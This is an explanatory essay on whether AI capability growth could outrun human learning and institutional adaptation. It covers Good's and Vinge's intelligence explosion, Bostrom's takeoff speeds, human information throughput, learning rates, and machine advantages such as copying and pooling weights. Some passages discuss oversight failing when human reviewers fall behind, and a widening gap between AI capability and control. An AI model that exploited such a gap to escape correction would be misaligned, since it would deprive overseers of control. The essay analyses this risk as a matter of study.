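# Can AI Progress Outpace Human Learning and Adaptation?

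## The argument and the terms it uses

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) outpaces human learning and adaptation if AI systems gain abilities that matter outside the laboratory faster than people and societies adjust to them. This adjustment, or adaptation, includes people learning, organisations changing how they work, and institutions such as legislatures and regulators changing rules and oversight.

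Writers on the future of AI have argued since around 1960 that machines could advance faster than people can keep up. Each new engineer takes years to train, whereas a second computer can run a copy of a finished program at once. If machines also took over the work of designing better machines, human researchers would no longer set the pace, and AI could improve faster, perhaps abruptly. Sceptics answer that the need for computing power and experiments would slow any such transition, as would firms, laws and habits, and that people would have time to adjust.

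### The premises and the evidence for them

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human thinking and learning have speed limits.
2. Machine improvement does not share those limits.
3. If machines come to drive their own improvement, the human limit stops governing the pace of progress in AI.
4. Adaptation still runs at human speed.
5. So change could outrun adaptation.

The evidence on human limits comes from experiments in psychology and neuroscience that measure throughput and sample efficiency. Throughput is the rate, in bits per second, at which a person turns information into choices or actions. Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Someone with low throughput may still learn quickly, for example by picking up a card game from one demonstration.

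For machines, the evidence is partly theory about what in the hardware or training sets the pace, and partly trends in test results. Researchers test successive frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and plot the results. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The doubling time of such a measure is how long it takes to double. A trend can show that machines have not yet reached a speed limit, but it cannot prove that no limit exists.

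Recursive self-improvement usually means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which are then better at that research. A little of this feedback is easy to get and has almost no effect. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its labour, and its next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast. The human limit stops governing the pace only after a system reaches what Bostrom calls crossover, the point past which its further improvement comes mainly from its own actions. The evidence on whether this can happen comes from formal models of growth and from developers' records of how much research their systems already do. The modellers investigate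 whether AI progress could become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power.

Evidence on the speed of adaptation includes field studies of workers and firms, statistics on diffusion (the spread of a technology into use across firms and households), and the dated records of legislatures and regulators.

Even if all four premises hold, AI might improve very quickly inside data centres while the world outside changes slowly, because some other input has become a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process however much the rest improves. *Superintelligence 6* reports this objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks slower processes would soon limit what faster thought could achieve. Economists study such limits through elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused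 by a one percent change in an input. If the elasticity for thinking is low, a great deal more thought would produce only a little more progress.

### Good and Vinge on speed

The statistician I. J. Good published the core of the argument in 1959. His report *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* describes a machine designing a better machine, followed by an "explosion" that ends the need for people to work. He gave a fuller version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

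Good was more careful about speed than that passage suggests. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980 and thought a million-fold speed advantage over the brain likely, but he did not conclude that machines would think a million times faster. The cortex, by his figures, has about five billion neurons working in parallel, so a rival machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too, and he guessed that it would use a very large artificial neural network. He also wrote that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. That is roughly 390 a day over seventy years. According to Good, a computer of the early 1960s could already store ten million statements but lacked the brain's facility in recall.

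Good did not say how long the intelligence explosion would take. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. His error suggests that he underestimated how hard the machine would be to build, but it isn't evidence against his claim about what would happen afterward.

Speed is central to Vernor Vinge's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge argued that once minds greater than human drive progress, it will be much more rapid and will include the creation of still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". He reasoned by analogy that animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which tries things out in the world, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Machines that ran such trials even faster would outpace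 people roughly as people outpace animals. Vinge thought the human era might be over a month or two after the first such machine, or even a day or two, though he admitted that he had only analogies to go on. His analogy shows that a new way of solving problems can be far faster than the one before it, but it is weaker for problems that can only be settled by running a trial in the world and waiting for the result.

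Vinge also distinguished a mind's speed from its quality. A human-equivalent mind running a million times faster would do a year of thinking in about half a minute, but he called this only "weak superhumanity". He suspected that a dog's mind running at very high speed would not reach a human insight even after a thousand years of dog's thinking. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That range, which he based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, ends in four years.

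Good expected that an instructor would first teach language to the machine, and that the machine would later teach the instructor, rapidly. Vinge observed that radical ideas had once taken decades to reach the general culture and now seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination. If they were right, people don't adapt at a fixed speed, because the technology that speeds up change can also speed up learning. But Vinge also thought that technical progress without superhuman minds would leave "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

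### Outpacing a person, a firm or a state

Response time is the time between a consequential change in AI and an adequate human or institutional response to it. What counts as adequate depends on who is responding.

People adapt to AI by learning skills, and AI outpaces that learning when a skill loses its value before its owner has had much use of it, as when someone trains for three years for a job that software can do after two. A person can also ignore this year's tool and learn next year's without being worse off. People who supervise AI systems have less freedom to wait. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of how safeguards on AI could fail, argue that a human reviewer controls nothing unless she has evidence she can use, enough time to weigh it, the power to step in, and some way to change what happens next. A reviewer who must approve decisions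 faster than she can read them has fallen behind, even if she knows the system well.

Organisations adapt by changing who does what, who checks it and which equipment they buy. Even if all of a firm's staff learn quickly, contracts, approval procedures and old software may prevent the firm from changing. A firm falls behind if its competitors have moved to the next generation of AI by the time it finishes reorganising around the previous one. The firm itself then bears much of the loss, though one with flexible enough procedures may be able to switch to the newer model cheaply.

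When an institution responds late, it harms other people, who live under the old rules in the meantime. Unlike an individual worker, a regulator with the right authority can also slow AI down by holding back a release until safeguards are ready. The speed of AI and the speed of law are therefore not independent.

A tool may outpace adaptation at one of these levels but not at another. A programmer might learn to use a coding assistant in a week, while her firm might need a year to change how it reviews code and the courts might take five years to settle who is liable for the assistant's mistakes.

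### Being late and falling further behind

If AI changes every four months and an adequate response takes twelve, people are always late. Whether they fall further and further behind is a separate matter, and Sienicki and Sienicki give each condition its own inequality. They write the lag as

τ_capability < τ_response

where τ_capability is the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed systems, and τ_response is the time needed to assess those changes and put an adequate response in place. For the gap, they let C_AI stand for the consequential capabilities of AI, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI does. The gap is G = C_AI − C_control. It widens when

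dC_AI/dt > dC_control/dt

or in words, when capability rises faster than the means of handling it. Control in this sense is narrower than adaptation, which also takes in such things as retraining a workforce, but the distinction carries over.

The table uses invented numbers to show that lag and gap do not always occur together. In every row, a change arrives every four months and each answer takes twelve months of work, so the lag inequality holds. Each cell shows capability minus control, followed by the resulting gap.

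| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal changes, work on each answer starts at once | 3 − 0 = 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 9 − 6 = 3 |
| Equal changes, one team that prepares one answer at a time | 3 − 0 = 3 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Growing changes that double capability each year, work on each answer starts at once | 2 − 1 = 1 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 8 − 4 = 4 |

If the changes are equal in size and work on each answer starts immediately, people always stay one year behind. If a single team faces three new changes a year and can answer only one, its backlog grows by two a year. If capability doubles each year, every change still gets its answer twelve months later, but the gap between capability and control also doubles each year because more happens during each year's delay. The ratio stays constant, with capability always twice control.

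Anyone who says that the gap is widening therefore has to say on what scale. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no common scale for capability and control, and they note that the choice of scale would change both the size of the gap and how fast it appears to grow. They present the inequality as a consequence of their notation, not as evidence that capability is growing faster than control. They also point out that a lag need not mean failure, since existing restrictions may already cover a change and a developer can postpone deployment. A constant gap may be unsafe from the start, while a widening one may stay within a safe margin for a while. For example, if safeguards could tolerate ten unanswered changes, the single team in the table would pass that limit only at the end of its fifth year.

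### Fast progress, sudden progress and takeoff

A discontinuity is a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted. Steady growth has no discontinuities, however steep it is. Thorstad notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. With a doubling time of four months, it would take a little over three years, and anyone with the early figures could have predicted the curve. Fast, steady progress leaves people little time to adapt, but they can see it coming, which they can't with a jump. After a jump, they may still catch up if progress slows. Finding out whether AI capabilities jump at some threshold requires measurement.

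Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6* gives Bostrom's three classes of takeoff, sorted by duration: slow takes decades or centuries, moderate takes months or years, and fast takes minutes to days. For most purposes two coarser labels are enough, with fast meaning days or months and slow meaning years or decades. The classes matter because they leave room for different responses. In a slow takeoff, states could pass laws and a new generation could go through school. A moderate one would leave time for emergency measures but probably not for ordinary legislation, and in a fast one only arrangements already in place would help. Bostrom considers a fast or moderate takeoff likely, without ruling out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* finds his case unpersuasive and identifies its most controversial assumption as the claim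 that AI near human level would either grow explosively or already be close to crossover.

The words "slow" and "fast" cause much confusion. AI Impacts, a research group, says the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous, and lists an economic test from the researcher Paul Christiano alongside Bostrom's durations. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so a takeoff that is "slow" in Christiano's sense could be over within years and count as moderate in Bostrom's. One contributor to an online discussion titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* was tempted to say long and short duration instead, and pointed out that a smooth takeoff can be short.

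Since Good, "intelligence explosion" has meant very rapid growth of machine intelligence driven by recursive self-improvement, though some economists reserve the term for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad doubts that growth anywhere near that fast could continue over many orders of magnitude. His doubts apply more to the explosion than to the question of adaptation, because the doubling case in the table needs only three years of ordinary exponential growth. His example of growth that did not last is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In a well-known 1960 model, it became infinite in 2026, but the United Nations has since projected that it will level off at around 11 billion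 by 2100. Although the model was wrong, people still had to find food and housing for the extra 2.4 billion while the population was growing.

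## Laboratory measurements of how fast people think and learn

In 1948 Claude Shannon published information theory, a mathematical account of telephone lines and other communication channels. Within a few years psychologists were applying it to people. They treated a person as a channel, with lamps or printed words as input and key presses as output, and calculated how many bits got through each second. Their results are the most direct evidence that human thinking has a speed limit. The evidence on learning comes from other kinds of measurement, which cover years rather than seconds.

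### How to measure throughput

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three such questions, so the choice carries three bits. If a person might take any of several actions, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty about what she will do is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Shannon called this quantity entropy. It is zero when an observer can predict the action with certainty.

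In 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick showed people between two and ten lamps, which flashed in random order, and timed how long they took to press the matching key. Their reaction time rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Lam and Zénon (2021) point out in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* that, surprisingly, this means people gained information at a constant rate however hard the task was. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment a year later and measured the choices in bits. Zheng and Meister (2024), in their survey *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the resulting rate at about 5 bits per second. At that rate, doubling the number of lamps adds one bit of information to each choice and about a fifth of a second to the reaction time.

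Paul Fitts extended the method to movement in 1954. His volunteers moved a forearm back and forth between targets, and he measured the difficulty of each movement in bits, as log₂(2A/W), where A is the distance to the target and W is its width. Reaching 16 centimetres to a target 2 centimetres wide is a 4-bit movement. Practised people achieved 10 to 12 bits per second, and the rate changed little when Fitts asked for different speeds or levels of accuracy.

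The task is essential to the measurement. Without one, the entropy of behaviour depends on how finely the observer looks, since a scratch of the toe contains more information in microns than in centimetres. Once the task is typing, two different keys count as different actions, but striking the same key in 91 or 92 milliseconds does not. Zheng and Meister therefore subtract the variation that has no bearing on the task:

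I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the entropy of the actions, and H(A|C) is the entropy that remains once an observer knows the task and everything the person has done so far. If the person makes no mistakes, H(A|C) is zero.

### Ten bits per second

Take a typist who copies a handwritten page at 120 words a minute. With five characters to a word, she makes 10 keystrokes a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each keystroke would carry about 4.7 bits and her throughput would be 47 bits per second. But English is predictable, and Shannon estimated in 1951 that a character of ordinary text carries only about one bit. So her rate is

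2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists slow down sharply when they have to type random letters, which shows that they rely on this predictability. Meister explained the calculation more simply to The Transmitter, saying that a typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and that choosing one of them takes about 10 bits.

Zheng and Meister made similar calculations for activities that researchers, games companies and record-keepers had timed over most of a century. The table gives a selection.

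| Activity | Bits per second | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | Record of 1,467 digits after five minutes of viewing |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 | Reaction times with different numbers of lamps |
| Typing English | 10 | 120 words a minute |
| Moving a forearm between targets | 10–12 | Fitts's movement experiments |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds |
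| Listening to a talk | 13 | 160 words a minute |
| Memorising the order of a deck of cards | 17.7 | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds |
| Reading English | 28–45 | 7 to 9 letters in each glance of 200 to 250 milliseconds |
| Speaking | 39 | Recordings in 17 languages |
| Recognising drawings of objects | 30–50 | Most viewers named two objects after half a second |

"About 10" is thus a round number for a range from 5 to 50 bits per second. The highest figures are also the least reliable. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that the speech figure includes much of the redundancy of language, and when they count a narrator's 160 words a minute in the same way as typing, it comes to only 13 bits per second. The reading figure assumes that every letter in a glance is new. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a measured reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction,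 which comes to about 20 bits per second at one bit per character. Many of the other people in the table were exceptional. The card and digit figures are world records, and Zheng and Meister remark that people reach their capacity only in special working conditions or under the pressure of competition, so ordinary office work probably runs well below 10 bits per second.

On the input side, they calculate that one cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second. The six million cones in each eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, a hundred million times what the typist uses. The ratio is smaller when measured at the optic nerve, which carries 100 million bits per second or less. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of about 10 million, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. The ratio compares what the cells could carry with what a person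 needs for one task, so it doesn't measure waste. Only the typist's rate matters for adaptation, since people learn about a new technology by reading, listening and trying it out.

Nobody knows why people think so slowly when a single neuron can transmit about 10 bits per second and the brain has around a hundred billion neurons. Part of the answer is that deliberate thinking is serial. People who face two tasks at once finish with one before they respond to the other, and chess grandmasters examine candidate moves one at a time, although examining them all together would be a great advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be much smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, and that it is a deep mystery why they can't.

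### A lower estimate, and a rate that varies

Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, tried to measure the capacity of cognitive control, the bottleneck that selects and prioritises what gets a person's attention. They showed 30 adults one, three or five arrows for between a quarter of a second and two seconds, covered the arrows with a mask, and asked which way the majority had pointed. When all the arrows pointed the same way, people were right about 96 to 98% of the time at almost any exposure. When three pointed one way and two the other, people were right 56% of the time at the shortest exposure, which is close to guessing, and 75% at the longest.

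To turn accuracy into a rate, Wu and colleagues assumed that people look at small groups of arrows until they find one in which all the arrows point the same way. When five arrows are split three to two, only one of the ten possible groups of three meets that condition, so a person looks at about 30 arrows on average, and log₂ 30 is 4.9 bits. They then found the scanning speed that best reproduced each person's accuracy. The mean capacity was 3.45 bits per second, and individuals ranged from 1.00 to 4.55.

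This estimate can't be compared directly with Zheng and Meister's 10, although both are given in bits per second. Wu and colleagues define capacity as the logarithm of the number of arrows a person scans per second, and 3.45 corresponds to about 11 arrows. Scanning twice as fast would add only one bit per second to their measure, whereas typing twice as fast would double a typist's throughput. The estimate also depends on the assumed search strategy, which fitted better than the alternatives they tried but wrongly predicted that a split of four to one would be harder than two to one. Wu and colleagues predict the same range for other kinds of thinking, but they tested only a single visual task.

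Lam and Zénon challenge the idea that people process information at a constant rate. Eleven people used a joystick to follow a target whose movements ranged from fairly predictable to erratic. People take about a quarter of a second to move their hand in response to what they see, so Lam and Zénon could separate movements that anticipated the target from corrections made after it moved. They counted only the corrections as real-time processing, and its rate ranged from 1 to 12 bits per second, rising as the target became harder to predict. They think people put effort where it improves their performance. The top of the range agrees with Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second, which therefore looks more like an upper limit than a steady speed. Practice teaches a person to anticipate what comes next, so they need fewer bits to do the same job, which is different from raising the limit.

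### Movement without deliberate thought

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for unconscious control of the body. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought the rates could be much higher if unconscious processes such as walking were counted. A person crossing rocky ground, for example, constantly adjusts dozens of joints to avoid falling.

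Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing, though mostly in perception. They use kittens raised among vertical stripes to dispute the idea that the brain stores far more of what it sees than a person can report. The kittens' visual cortex adapted to a world in which lines ran within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180. Even if it adapted perfectly, the kittens learned only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This is a good reply about perception, but it doesn't settle how much information goes into walking.

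Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, suggests how both sides could be right. Someone solving a Rubik's cube chooses which face to turn a few times a second. The fingers, the spinal cord, the sense of touch and the cube's mechanism then carry out each complex movement without conscious thought. Zheng and Meister count the choices, while Sauerbrei's objection is about the execution. The choices matter more for most of the adjustments AI requires. A lawyer reading a new statute or a programmer checking machine-written code is thinking deliberately, and Sauerbrei accepts the limit for that kind of thinking. But a good deal of the skill a surgeon needs to work with a robot is in the execution, which Zheng and Meister do not count.

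### Brain-computer interfaces as a remedy

A direct connection to the brain might remove the limit if the mouth and hands were the slow parts. Elon Musk said the purpose of his company Neuralink, which makes brain implants, was to solve people's bandwidth problem with a faster interface that would let them live in symbiosis with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well. They infer from blindfolded speedcubing that the hands are not the bottleneck, because competitors spend about as long studying the cube before putting on the blindfold as they do turning it. If the hands were the bottleneck, turning would take most of the time.

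When the paper was written, brain-computer interfaces were still far below the limit. One system decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, about half the typist's speed. Both are valuable to people who cannot move or speak, but they are slower than a healthy person's hands.

Jiang is somewhat more hopeful. He distinguishes between the electrical signals an implant can record, the brain states a computer can decode from those signals, and what the user means to express. More electrodes record more signals and can reduce errors, and a computer that predicts the next word saves the user some choices. But a word may be active in the brain while the user is still deciding whether to say it, or after she has decided not to, so she still has to select and confirm her words. As the other steps get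 faster, this one increasingly limits the overall speed, so Jiang expects real gains but strongly diminishing returns.

Jiang argues that physical skills are even harder to speed up. Copying the activity pattern of a pianist's cortex into someone else's brain would help only if the pattern also matched the recipient's hands, muscles and senses, which become coordinated through practice. Stimulation might make practice more effective without replacing it. He leaves open whether an implant could write purely factual knowledge into the brain.

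He argues from how bodies and brains work together, and reports no experiment in which people with better implants reached a limit. All the existing estimates come from people using ordinary bodies, so a faster stream of thought inside the head remains possible. Jiang calls its size an empirical question. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist interviewed by Scientific American, thinks neural engineering may never get past the limit, but he also says nobody knows why it exists. A confident prediction either way is premature until someone can explain the limit.

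### How fast people learn

Throughput sets a very loose upper bound on learning. A person who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for a hundred years would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that the connections between neurons could hold around 50 terabytes, so storage space does not limit how much people learn.

Actual learning is much slower than the bound. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that a 20-year-old native speaker of American English knows about 42,000 words, not counting inflected forms. At 238 words a minute, she could read a list of them in about three hours, but learning them took her twenty years, an average of about six a day. In that time she heard or read between 30 million and 400 million words. A large language model trains on at least a thousand times as many. Good's limit of about 390 statements a day is also far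 below the bound, since a person could read that many ten-word statements in about a quarter of an hour.

Learning takes time partly for biological reasons. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) reviews how connections between neurons change. Some strengthen for only minutes or hours. Longer-lasting changes require the cell to make new proteins, and the small outgrowths on which many connections sit often appear over days. In one experiment Cook describes, mice trained with many repetitions remembered a reward for weeks, while mice trained with fewer forgot it. Cook's own theory, that lasting memories reside in the cell nucleus, is speculative, but these time scales don't depend on it. A person can understand a new idea in a minute but still need several days of repetition to remember it reliably.

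Skills also need repetition, and the returns diminish. The people in Wu and colleagues' experiment came back for a second session between one and fourteen days after the first, and their capacity rose from 3.23 to 3.68. On a logarithmic scale that looks modest, but it means scanning about 13 arrows a second instead of 9, after some 45 minutes of practice. Gains do not continue at that pace. Psychologists often describe practice with a power law,

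T = aN⁻ᵇ

where T is the time a task takes after N repetitions, a is the time at the first attempt, and b says how steeply the time falls. If b is 0.3, every tenfold increase in practice halves the time. Going from 10 repetitions to 100 takes 90 more attempts, and the next halving takes another 900. People who use a new tool can therefore become competent fairly soon while experts go on improving for years.

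Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli surveyed Argentine chess players in 2007 and found that those who became masters had needed about 11,000 hours of practice on average, or ten years at three hours a day. The quickest needed about 3,000 hours and the slowest more than 23,000. The rules of chess stayed the same throughout, but someone training for a job that AI is changing may have to relearn parts of it before she has mastered the rest.

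### What throughput leaves out

Zheng and Meister write that humans get by on 10 bits per second because their ancestors lived where the world changed slowly enough. They predict that machines will excel at any task people now perform, simply because computing power doubles every two years, and that people will then have to stay out of the machines' way, as snails should stay off highways. These predictions do not follow from the measurements, because high throughput is useful only to a system that can already do the task. A typical American home downloads about 262 million bits per second, according to The New York Times (2024), but its router does not understand the films it transmits.

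Bits also don't measure how valuable a thought is. Sayood (2018) explains in *Information Theory and Cognition* that information theory deals with whole sets of possible messages, whereas a person thinking cares about a particular message. A hundred random letters carry 470 bits but mean nothing, while a surgeon's decision whether to operate carries at most one bit, even if it draws on years of training. Shannon warned against applying his theory too freely outside engineering, and the psychologist Lee Cronbach made a similar complaint about its use in psychology.

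People who share a background can also convey more with fewer bits. In an experiment that Xie and Alanwar cite, one person repeatedly described abstract figures to a partner. One description began as a long sentence about someone skating with both arms out and ended as "the ice skater". What the pair had learned together let three words convey what had taken a dozen, without either of them speaking faster. A team that works with the same AI system for months can shorten its communication in much the same way.

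No one person has to learn everything a society knows. A reader can get through a 90,000-word book in a little over six hours, even if its author spent a decade on the research. Specialisation saves time too. Xie and Alanwar give the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of a speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech but still uses the word "elm" correctly, because the community has experts who can. Legislators can likewise rely on engineers without becoming engineers themselves. Groups can also create new things quickly. Xie and Alanwar describe how deaf children at a newly expanded school in Nicaragua turned the private gestures they had used at home into a language with a hierarchical structure within two cohorts of pupils. The innovations came from children who had joined before the age of about ten, so even this fast change depended on the arrival of young pupils.

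Sharing ideas also takes time, because people can mean different things by the same word. Among a hundred people, researchers found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for a common noun such as "penguin", and each person assumed that the others meant the same thing. People are unlikely to agree more closely on words like "safe" or "autonomous", so experts from several fields who must agree on a rule for AI will spend some of their time working out what the others mean.

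Parallel learning also doesn't shorten any one person's training. If a new AI system calls for expertise that nobody has, ten thousand students can begin on the same day, but each still needs as long as she would have needed alone. In research, this training time has grown. *Age and Great Invention* (2010), by the economist Benjamin Jones, found that Nobel laureates and great inventors began producing major ideas about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at its start. Jones attributes the delay to the "burden of knowledge", meaning that as discoveries accumulate, newcomers have to learn more before they can add to them. People can respond by specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams, which reduces how much each person has to learn but makes coordination harder.

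Jones's finding applies to people who advance knowledge, and most people who have to adapt to AI don't do that. An accountant can learn to use a new program without reaching the frontier of any field. Someone who has to judge whether the most advanced systems are safe has much more to learn, because she needs to understand both the systems and the field in which they might do harm.

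## Why machine learning need not run at human speed

A medical student and an artificial neural network both learn through small changes to a very large number of connections. The student's changes happen only as fast as cells make proteins, and nobody can copy them into another person's brain. The network's connections are numbers, called weights, stored in a computer's memory. Engineers can adjust the weights on faster chips or on thousands of chips at once, copy them when training is finished, or rewrite the program that adjusts them. Some of these steps speed up thinking and others speed up learning, while copying only speeds up the spread of an existing skill.

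### Faster hardware

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares the speeds of the parts of brains and computers. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor completes about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than about 120 metres per second, while optical links carry them at the speed of light. As Good recognised, a ratio of component speeds is not a ratio of thinking speeds, but the comparison does suggest that the speed of nerve cells does not limit machines. A program that thinks as fast as a person on today's chips would think faster on better ones.

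Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, worked out the effect of greater speed alone. He assumed that a human-level AI already existed and that ten years of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, then made it 1,000 times as fast for the same money. The last column of the table converts his figures back into human time.

| Task | Time for the machine | Implied time for a person |
|---|---|---|
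| Read an average book | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| Take a college course, with homework | 10 minutes | 167 hours |
| Write a book, with research | 2 or 3 hours | 2,000 to 3,000 hours |
| Produce a lifetime's intellectual output | a couple of weeks | about 38 years |

The first figure is too low. At ordinary reading speed a 90,000-word book takes over six hours, so a machine 1,000 times as fast would need about 23 seconds. A thousandfold gain in ten years requires speed to double every year. If it doubled every two years, the gain would be 32-fold and the course would take about five hours. That would still be very fast, but it assumes the course consists entirely of reading and thinking, whereas a chemistry practical takes as long as the reaction does.

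Faster hardware therefore speeds up thinking, as well as learning when the material is already digital. Like Vinge, Hall distinguishes speed from ability. He suggests that a sped-up mind of average intelligence might only get a lot of work done, while one as clever as a research scientist might improve itself. He thought unlimited self-improvement would require a whole community of machines at the scientists' level, so he expected any takeoff to be slower than Vinge feared.

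### Many copies

Ten thousand copies of a program can finish a job sooner than one copy if the job divides into parts, though they can't speed up a single chain of reasoning. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, relay OpenAI's account of a large example. In September 2026 the company announced a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had tried different approaches at once, shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. They reached the proposed solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 putting it into a form that a proof-checking program could verify. One agent would have needed about a hundred years to work the same number of hours, though some of that effort presumably went into approaches that failed.

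Copying also changes how a skill spreads, because only the first copy has to be trained. AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind built to play board games, used 5,000 specialised chips to generate practice games and another 64 to learn from them. The finished player ran on one machine with four chips. If the chips had been interchangeable, the 5,000 could then have run 1,250 copies of the finished player. But every copy has the same weaknesses, so an opponent who finds a weakness in one can use it against all of them.

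Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued that digital systems have a further advantage because copies can pool what they learn. Suppose a thousand copies start with the same weights and each reads different documents. Each copy calculates how much to raise or lower every weight to reduce its errors. The computers then average these adjustments and apply the result to every copy, so each benefits from documents it never read. The copies must be identical because a given weight has to do the same job in each of them. No two brains are wired alike, so a teacher can't pass on the strengths of her neural connections. She has to put what she knows into words, at roughly 10 bits per second, and her pupil has to reconstruct that knowledge from them.

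A full set of adjustments for a network with a billion weights, at 16 bits each, comes to 16 billion bits, which would take about fifty years to convey at the teacher's rate. Many of those bits are probably redundant, and a good sentence can be more useful than millions of them, so the ratio exaggerates the advantage. Still, the advantage is real, and developers have used it routinely for years. Pooling adjustments reduces the time that learning takes, but not the total amount of experience it requires. It also normally happens during training, before developers release the copies. OpenAI's 10,000 agents exchanged findings, which is closer to colleagues comparing notes than to sharing weights.

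### Go, chess and shogi

Two programs from 2017 combined speed, copies and pooling. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described one of them, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It learned Go without studying human games, starting with random play. In each position, its network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. A search guided by those estimates then ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds and usually picked a stronger move than the network would have alone. Training adjusted the network to agree more closely with the search and with the game's final result. The improved network made the next searches stronger, and the cycle repeated.

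AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat a later version of AlphaGo by 89 games to 11. That version had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

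AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to three games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give these figures:

| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Time taken to overtake a champion program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | under 2 hours (Elmo) |
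| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |

The chess run gives a rough estimate of how much each mechanism contributed. AlphaZero took 40 milliseconds per move, so a game of 100 moves, counting both sides, lasted about 4 seconds. That is 900 times as fast as a game that takes two people an hour. Playing one game at a time, it would have finished about 8,100 games in nine hours. To reach 44 million, it had to play some 5,400 games at a time, or roughly one for each of the 5,000 chips. Pooling then let a single player learn from all these games. Raw calculation speed mattered less than one might expect. In the match that followed, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, and it lost none of the 100 games.

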